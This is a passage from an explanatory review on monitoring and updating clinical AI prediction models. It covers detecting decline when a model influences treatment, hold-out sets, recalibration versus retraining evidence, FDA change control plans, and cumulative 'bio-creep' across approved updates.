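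They crossed their three requirements with two sources of data. In one, doctors choose freely. In the other, the hospital randomises patients to follow-up or none, with known probabilities that favour the model's recommendation. Each combination needs different assumptions:

| Requirement | If doctors choose | If the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum PPV and negative predictive value for all patients | No unmeasured confounding, positivity, and a preliminary study of how doctors choose | Positivity, which the design guarantees |
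| The same for each chosen subgroup | As above, plus a limit for each subgroup | Positivity, plus a limit for each subgroup |
| No over-confident risks for any type of patient | No unmeasured confounding | None about who gets treatment |

All six use a form of CUSUM chart, which tracks a running total. For the third requirement, the chart adds the amount by which each patient's prediction was too extreme, minus a tolerance of 0.02. If the model predicts a 10% risk, the total rises by 0.88 for a patient who is readmitted and falls by 0.12 for one who is not. If the true risk is also 10%, the average change per patient is −0.02 and the total stays low. If the true risk rises to 30%, the average change is +0.18 and the total climbs. The chart needs no weights because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient actually received.

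Feng and colleagues trained a random forest on 5,000 simulated patients, each with two characteristics, and then left the model unchanged. When doctors chose who got follow-up, they followed the model closely. About 86% of patients whose predicted risk was 30 percentage points lower with follow-up got it, compared with 65% under randomisation. After 500 patients, the true risks suddenly moved towards 50% by 10 or 20 percentage points, which left the model over-confident. The change affected everyone, a known subgroup making up 40% of patients, or a group of 35% that did not match any subgroup on the charts. It applied either to patients with follow-up or to those without, giving 12 scenarios. The control limits allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

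The third requirement consistently gave the fastest detection among the six methods, and its lead tended to be largest when the decline was small or affected few patients. It was fastest even though the limits the researchers set for the other two, the overall requirement and the subgroup requirement, made them more sensitive than usual. Which of those two worked better depended on how widespread the decline was and whether it fell within a known subgroup.

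A naive chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect the change when the whole population changed, but this was partly because the positive predictive value (PPV) had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other scenarios, the chart was among the slowest.

Randomising patients sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those without. The slowdown occurred because doctors making their own decisions left more patients without follow-up, which provided more data on that group. Randomising made little difference for the third requirement. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking routine data for over-confident risk estimates is a reasonable strategy for this model.

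That conclusion assumes there is no unmeasured confounding. The simulation guaranteed this because its doctors made decisions using only the model's predictions. Real doctors also look at the patient, and a hospital cannot test from its records whether that has biased the chart. The third requirement is also harder to explain, because doctors and regulators are not used to thinking in sums of over-confidence. A hospital might use the third requirement as the early alarm, then report PPV when it investigates.

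### Monitoring only untreated patients

An earlier method, described by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoids modelling treatment. It monitors only the patients who got standard care, whose outcomes the extra treatment has not altered.

Judging the model only on untreated patients fails for overall measures but can work for calibration. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 50%, and is right about both groups. Doctors treat 10 of the first group and 80 of the second. Of the 110 untreated patients, 19 have the event, or 17%, compared with 30% if no one had been treated. If doctors come to trust the model more, the 17% will fall further even if the model is just as accurate. But the untreated patients in each group still have rates of 10% and 50%, as long as doctors choose whom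 to treat by predicted risk alone.

The method also tolerates some unmeasured confounding if it stays constant. If doctors always leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, the untreated patients in the second group may have a rate of 40% instead of 50%. A later fall to 30% would still show up as a ten-point change. The chart adds up the differences between observed and expected outcomes, each multiplied by the model's prediction or other inputs. A computer recalculates the control limit as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing.

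The weakness is that the most important patients may be missing from the chart. In simulations where risk changed most among high-risk patients, the alarm came considerably later when doctors treated nearly everyone with a risk above 50%, because few of the affected patients stayed on the chart. The chart also lost power, by up to 30%, when doctors changed how they chose patients to treat at the same time as the risks changed.

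Feng and colleagues tried this earlier method on a model of nausea after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients at UCSF. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had started in May. The pandemic had altered who had surgery, and the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. Because the model had never guided anyone's care, the example shows that the chart can detect drift but doesn't test whether it can cope with a model's own influence on outcomes.

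### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

A hospital that mistakes the fall in the rate of shock from 40% to 24% for drift may retrain the model on the new outcomes. The new version would predict a risk of 24%, so a doctor who treats only above 30% would leave these patients untreated, and 40% of them would go into shock. The next retraining would raise the predicted risk back to 40%, and the doctor would start treating such patients again.

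If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a general theory without medical data, describes one update as

new prediction = s + β × old prediction

where s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model and β is the strength of the model's influence. Let s be an untreated risk of 40%, and let each extra point of predicted risk prompt enough treatment to prevent half a point of real risk, so that β is −0.5. Successive versions then predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and approach 26.7%. At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, yet a doctor who reads 26.7% as the risk without treatment will underestimate it by a third. If predictions are self-fulfilling, β is positive. With s at 20% and β at 0.5, the predicted risk climbs from 20% to 40%.

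The sequence settles only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt shows that a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, widens that range to between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In medicine, the penalty would understate the risk by design, so someone would have to reverse the division before a doctor saw the prediction.

Two updates are also enough to recover the original risk, s. Here β is (30 − 20)/(20 − 40), or −0.5, and s is 20 + 0.5 × 40, or 40%. This works only if nothing but the model changed between the updates, but hospitals usually retrain because something else has changed.

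Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-fulfilling loop in intensive care. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without it, and the retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some such patients, but the hospital can't learn this from its records because none of them received it.

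The best-known estimate of the damage also comes from a simulation, which Vaid and colleagues ran in 2023 using data on 130,000 intensive care admissions in two health systems. A model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). A model can also degrade the data used to train other models, according to a report on the same study in I.M. Matters, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). For example, an alert that prevents kidney failure also changes which patients die, and therefore the data that a mortality model is trained on.

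Newer work mostly refines the theory. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops that act through the outcome from those that act through the patient's characteristics. In the second kind, a warning might lead a doctor to lower a patient's blood pressure, and the next version of the model is then trained on the lowered reading. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which is about testing whether predictions affect outcomes, cites research in which over-reliance on a model raised the false positive rate of its retrained version.

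Field studies have examined how medical AI affects care. Feng and colleagues cite studies of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that made doctors order antibiotics sooner and was followed by fewer deaths and less organ failure. How readily doctors used an alert depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the system's influence probably changes over time. No hospital seems to have published what happened when it retrained such a model on outcomes the model had changed.

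### Withholding the prediction from some patients

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the model calculates a risk score that nobody sees. Their doctors treat them as they would without the model, and the hospital uses their outcomes to check or retrain it. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, even if the hospital records every treatment.

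In the septic shock example, if the model flags 1,000 patients a year and the hospital withholds the flag for a random 100, about 40 of those 100 would go into shock, instead of 24 with the flag. The hospital would estimate the PPV at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 50%, but there would be 16 extra cases of shock. In practice, doctors would recognise some of these patients without the flag. This would reduce the number of extra cases, but it also means that the hold-out set measures risk under ordinary care, not risk without treatment.

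The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that doctors should use the best information available for the patient they are treating, and patients in the set lose a useful warning for the benefit of others, perhaps without knowing it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that the alternative also harms people, because without a hold-out set, updates gradually make the scores worse for everyone, and that harm has no limit. Patients in the set go without a score but can still have every treatment.

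Asking for consent would answer part of the objection but bias the data, since volunteers differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but it makes care depend on where someone lives. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds. They accept that a hold-out set may not be justifiable, even with volunteers, if going without the score could cause serious harm.

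Their reply is strongest for a model that nobody has shown to help patients, because withholding it may do them no harm. It is much weaker for a system like TREWS, because a hospital could hardly tell a family that it had hidden a sepsis warning to keep its training data clean. For such systems, a small hold-out set may be easier to defend if it includes only patients near the treatment threshold, where doctors are least sure what to do, but it would not show how the model performs for patients at higher risk.

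### Judging patients' outcomes instead

A hospital could also test whether patients do better with the model than without it, instead of checking whether its predictions came true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test, in which some care teams get the model and others do not. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy model was harmful, because more deaths would have occurred among patients whose teams used it. Comparing outcomes before and after installation is cheaper, but other changes in care can then be mistaken for the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that the FDA's principles for machine learning and for change control plans focus on predictive performance, which can't protect patients from a self-fulfilling model.

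However, Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take several years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no randomisation. If a hospital treats everyone above a fixed risk threshold, patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes shows the effect of treatment. This approach, called regression discontinuity, works even when treatment strictly follows the threshold, which makes weighting impossible. It normally requires a fixed model and threshold, because otherwise earlier patients' results affect who gets treated later. To allow for changes, the method calculates the score each patient would have had under every earlier version of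 the model and compares patients whose whole series of scores is similar.

One test used a simulated heart-disease programme that moved its threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. In a simulated drug programme, it estimated a fall in cholesterol of 2.0 mg/dL, when the true fall was 1.7. To use the method, hospitals would have to keep every old version of the model, and doctors would have to follow the threshold. The estimate also applies only to patients close to the threshold, so a model that had begun to miss the sickest patients could still pass.

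## Evidence on updating a model that has declined

After confirming a decline and checking that the model's own effect on patients' care doesn't explain it, a manufacturer can change the threshold, recalibrate the predicted risks or retrain the model. Retraining changes the model most and needs the most labelled cases, but in tests on past records it often did no better than recalibration. Any of these updates also creates a new version that nobody has yet monitored in use.

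### What each repair changes

Changing a model's threshold changes which patients it flags but not their scores. The researchers in the Scottish breast screening service did this after the software upgrade. It requires enough confirmed cases to estimate the model's sensitivity at the new threshold. If the model catches 90 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still runs from 83% to 94%.

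Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks themselves:

logit(new risk) = a + b · logit(old risk)

The simplest form of recalibration keeps b at 1 and estimates only a. In the earlier clinic with 2% prevalence, setting a to −1.69 turns a predicted 50% into the correct 15.5%. Also estimating b corrects predicted risks that are too extreme. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it can't reverse a fall in AUC. For a tool that shows only a yes or a no, changing a has the same effect as moving the threshold.

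If a share p of n patients has the outcome, the standard error of a is at least 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). With 250 patients and an outcome rate of 10%, this minimum is 0.21, so chance could easily change a correct risk of 10% to 8% or 12%. With 1,000 patients, it falls to about 0.11.

Retraining re-estimates some or all of the model's parameters, which may number in the dozens for a regression and in the millions for an imaging network. It can improve the ranking, but it can also fit chance patterns when there are few labels. *Learning from drops*, on AI for cancer blood tests, recommends recalibration when the ranking is intact and re-estimation when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed substantially. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* adds that when the ranking is good, recalibration often corrects the predicted risks about as well as more complex revision.

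### Trials on past records

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many labels each update requires. They built a score for reported suicide attempts from a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys, up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overstated the average risk in three of the four surveys. They then updated the score using 250 to 4,000 newly labelled students and tested each update on other students.

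With 250 labels, retraining lowered the median AUC by about 0.04, and changing only the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. About 10% of the students reported an attempt, so retraining had to estimate some 30 or more coefficients from roughly 25 attempts. The new intercept brought calibration close to ideal in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels and in 92% to 100% with 2,000 labels. Some of the change over time may reflect a change in who answered the survey, because its response rate fell from 60% to 35%.

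*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reported a similar result in 2021 for models updated repeatedly. Every updating strategy performed better than leaving the model unchanged. Refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which updated models were less well calibrated than the original when the event rate stayed constant. When the event rate rose or fell, the original model's error grew with each period and updating corrected it. Ma and colleagues cite a study of real records from about 13.1 million visits, in which a suicide risk model stayed accurate and rebuilding it every year did not consistently improve it.

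These results favour updating a model when monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes how Davis and colleagues tested this approach on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their monitoring prompted one retraining and two recalibrations. They compared the updated model with the original and with a model retrained every year. The updated model ended up better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

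During COVID-19, models needed updating much sooner. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested three types of model that predicted survival in patients admitted to hospital in New York City. After every 500 new patients, the researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a limit. All three types stayed calibrated through the waves of the pandemic. In the study of nausea after surgery, where the fixed model set off an alarm in late 2020, Feng and colleagues found that a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. How long an update lasts therefore seems to depend mostly on how fast patients and care are changing.

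Nearly all this evidence comes from risk models that run on records or questionnaires. Imaging models may benefit more from retraining, because a new scanner can make the model worse at ranking cases. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Continual retraining outperformed occasional retraining, and both outperformed the original model.

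Few hospitals seem to update their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated seven (13%) after installation. They recalibrated four of these and removed inputs from two. By contrast, the developers of QRISK, a family of risk models, update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

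### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, having to file again after a significant change can discourage even a simple repair. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this. The FDA finalised its guidance on PCCPs in December 2024 and issued the current edition in August 2025. The guidance is non-binding and applies to all three routes to market.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise what a plan must contain:

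- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, and states how often it will make them, whether software will apply them automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update. The protocol also covers monitoring and the conditions for going back to an earlier version.
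- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

A manufacturer that follows the plan exactly can release the update without another submission. If an update fails its test because of the change itself, then according to the December 2024 edition, the manufacturer should record the failure and withhold the update. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company could extend a skin lesion tool to more smartphones with adequate cameras, but would need a new submission to add thermal imaging.

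The guidance allows plans to cover new versions of imaging equipment, so a plan could in principle have covered a repair like the one in Scotland. But the manufacturer would have had to foresee that kind of upgrade and specify how it would choose and test a new threshold.

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, public documents described all four elements that the researchers looked for. In its *2025 Year in Review*, the consultancy Innolitics counted 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025, or about 10%, which suggests that use is growing. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a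 possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not been identified.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A provider that defines future changes during the first conformity assessment does not need a new assessment when it makes them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

One company has published the results of an update under a US plan. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Its second version adds another type of neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, equivalent to detecting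 the disease in three more patients, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

The plan allowed the new version to be up to ten points worse than the old one. Measured sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so the update passed easily. But the interval includes zero, so it is hard to call the update a proven improvement, and a ten-point margin is large for a device that finds 41% of cases. The plan also required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, which limits how far a series of updates could lower them.

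### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Suppose a model finds 180 of 200 cancers and each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the version before. After ten updates it could find only 160, although no single comparison would show a loss of more than two cancers. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

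*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates model updates under six approval rules. In general, an update is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than five points worse and at least one is better. The rules differ in which earlier versions an update is compared with.

In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching the measures each time. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The final sensitivities were:

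| Rule | What a new version has to match | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | Becomes useless | 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version, with a reward for proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

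About nine approved updates under Reset lowered sensitivity by seven points. Baseline prevented most of that loss, but it worked badly when the original model was poor. Almost any later version could then match the original, so the rule approved about 42 updates and let performance fluctuate.

BAC (bad approval count) also limits mistakes across many tests, allowing at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 rounds. With one proposal per round, each test is allowed an error rate of a little over 1% instead of the usual 5%. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) raises the limit whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer with a good record can update faster.

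This caution reduces the benefit of good updates. In a simulation where a model kept learning from new data, average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% if every update went through, 84.0% under Reset, 82.5% under BAC or BABR, and 57.4% if the first model stayed in place.

The protection also depends on conditions staying fairly constant, but a manufacturer is most likely to update its model when the data shift. When the versions' relative merits kept changing over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the fixed model, because bad versions looked good at certain moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still control errors under such shifts.

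The December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance calls for comparing each new version with both the original and the last one. This prevents the worst outcome under Reset, but it may not protect improvements. With a five-point margin, a model could improve from 80% to 90% and then fall to 86%, 82% and 78%. No version would be more than five points below its predecessor or the original, but the last would be 12 points below the best. BAC would stop the fall at 86%. An appendix to the guidance also includes a question about how manufacturers will compare an update with "previously validated versions". That comparison could protect improvements, but manufacturers would still choose the margin.

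Creep can also occur between products. A new 510(k) device must match its predicate as it was before any changes under a PCCP. But once a version with those changes gets its own clearance, it can become the predicate for the next device.

### Reusing one test set

A manufacturer that tests every update on the same patients will tend to select versions that happen to suit those patients. Suppose it tests 20 candidates on the same 200 cancers, and each has a true sensitivity of 90%. Each measured sensitivity would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so if the candidates' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 94%. The selected candidate's expected sensitivity on new patients would still be 90%. Similar candidates miss many of the same cancers, which reduces this overestimate, but it can grow when developers use each result to design the next candidate.

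FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Feng and colleagues mention two methods from general machine learning. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, so small lucky gains give the developer no information. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues compares a result on the training data with the result on the test data. The developer sees only the training result if the two are close, and otherwise sees the test result with random noise added.

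Neither method helps if an update needs an input that nobody recorded for the earlier patients. Fibresolve's manufacturer could reuse its test set partly because lung capacity was on record for 271 of the 300 patients. The reused data allow a direct comparison of the two versions, but they came from registries and trials that ran from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how well either version works on today's patients and scanners.

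Feng and colleagues instead tested each update only on newly collected patients. This avoids reusing test data and reflects current care, but every update needs new labels. According to later work on monitoring, the data used to update a model must also stay separate from the data used to monitor it. If a hospital with 200 cancers a year uses half of them for retraining, a monitoring chart that needs 60 cancers to detect a decline will take about seven months instead of four.

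### What retraining research lacks

Ong and colleagues argue that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining models. Their paper is a perspective, not a systematic review, and draws on selected literature and two examples from their own work on eye scans, where incompatible equipment makes the problem easy to see.

A model that outlines a layer of blood vessels behind the retina was trained only on healthy eyes. In eyes with age-related macular degeneration, it mislabelled diseased tissue as that layer. Researchers retrained it on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, and in the published example the new outline closely matched the manual one.

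In the other example, an almost ten-year-old model trained on scans from one type of scanner failed on scans from others. The team used the original model to label scans from the new device, then trained a second model on those labels while deliberately distorting the images. This avoids much of the manual labelling, but the second model can also learn the original's mistakes. For both examples, the paper shows individual scans rather than error rates across patients, so it demonstrates that retraining can work, but not how often.

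Researchers do not know the minimum number of labelled scans needed for each stage of disease, how to predict when a model will get worse, or how retraining affects different groups of patients. They have no agreed threshold for retraining. Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns to handle diseased eyes but loses its ability to handle healthy ones. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the model's old abilities as well as its new ones.

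Ong and colleagues also describe obstacles that arise before retraining. When they exported the same eye scan in three file formats, small pixel differences caused the model to make errors on two of them. Researchers often do not share their code or model, and may believe that new models attract more funding and better publications than maintenance.

They conclude from their examples that the extent and nature of a decline matter more than its source when choosing a repair. This seems too strong. In the readmission study where two hospitals had extracted their data differently, retraining could have seemed right given the size of the decline, but the right repair was to correct the extraction.

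### Devices built on another company's model

If a manufacturer builds on another company's general-purpose model and the supplier replaces that model, the device can give different answers even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) offers limited help because it has to describe specific changes in advance, and FDA wants a justification for each planned change to a model's architecture. A manufacturer can hardly provide this for a version its supplier has not yet announced. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

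Such changes can improve or worsen performance. Many rheumatologists thought the AI scribe's notes had improved after its update, while GREEN's scores for radiology reports agreed much less with experts when the same language model reasoned at length. Running an unchanged model differently can therefore affect its performance.

A manufacturer can measure the effect of an update by running the old and new versions on the same labelled cases. Suppose the old version is right on 360 of 400 cases and the new one on 344. If the two versions had been tested on different patients, the four-point fall could be due to chance. Because both were tested on the same patients, the manufacturer can count the answers that changed. If 25 went from right to wrong and nine from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

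The test is useful only if the manufacturer can run it before the switch. To do so, the manufacturer could keep a copy of the general model on its own computers, or have a contract that guarantees access to a fixed version and notice before that version is withdrawn. Otherwise, the new version would be used on patients before the manufacturer had tested it.

### Updating often or keeping a fixed model

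Frequent updates leave little time to learn how well each version works. If a hospital sees 200 cancers a year and gets a new version every quarter, each version is used on about 50, too few to distinguish even a ten-point fall in sensitivity from chance. A model kept for two years is used on 400 cancers, and if it detects 360, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 87% to 93%. Pooling results across hospitals would reduce this disadvantage.

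A fixed model's record is useful only while conditions stay similar. The record from 2019 would have been a poor guide in 2020, and in the Scottish service the existing record lost its value on the day of each upgrade. The trials support keeping a model fixed until monitoring finds a problem more strongly than they support updating it on a schedule. If the model's ranking of cases is intact, recalibration is the safer first repair because it needs fewer labels and changes less of the model. Retraining makes more sense when the ranking has worsened and the manufacturer has enough recent cases to both train and test the model.

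Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for products that need faster updates. Automatic rules would approve changes, and human experts would carry out a full review every couple of years. The manufacturer could also keep the old version running silently on the same patients. This would show whether the new version is still better under current conditions and leave a working version to return to if it is not.
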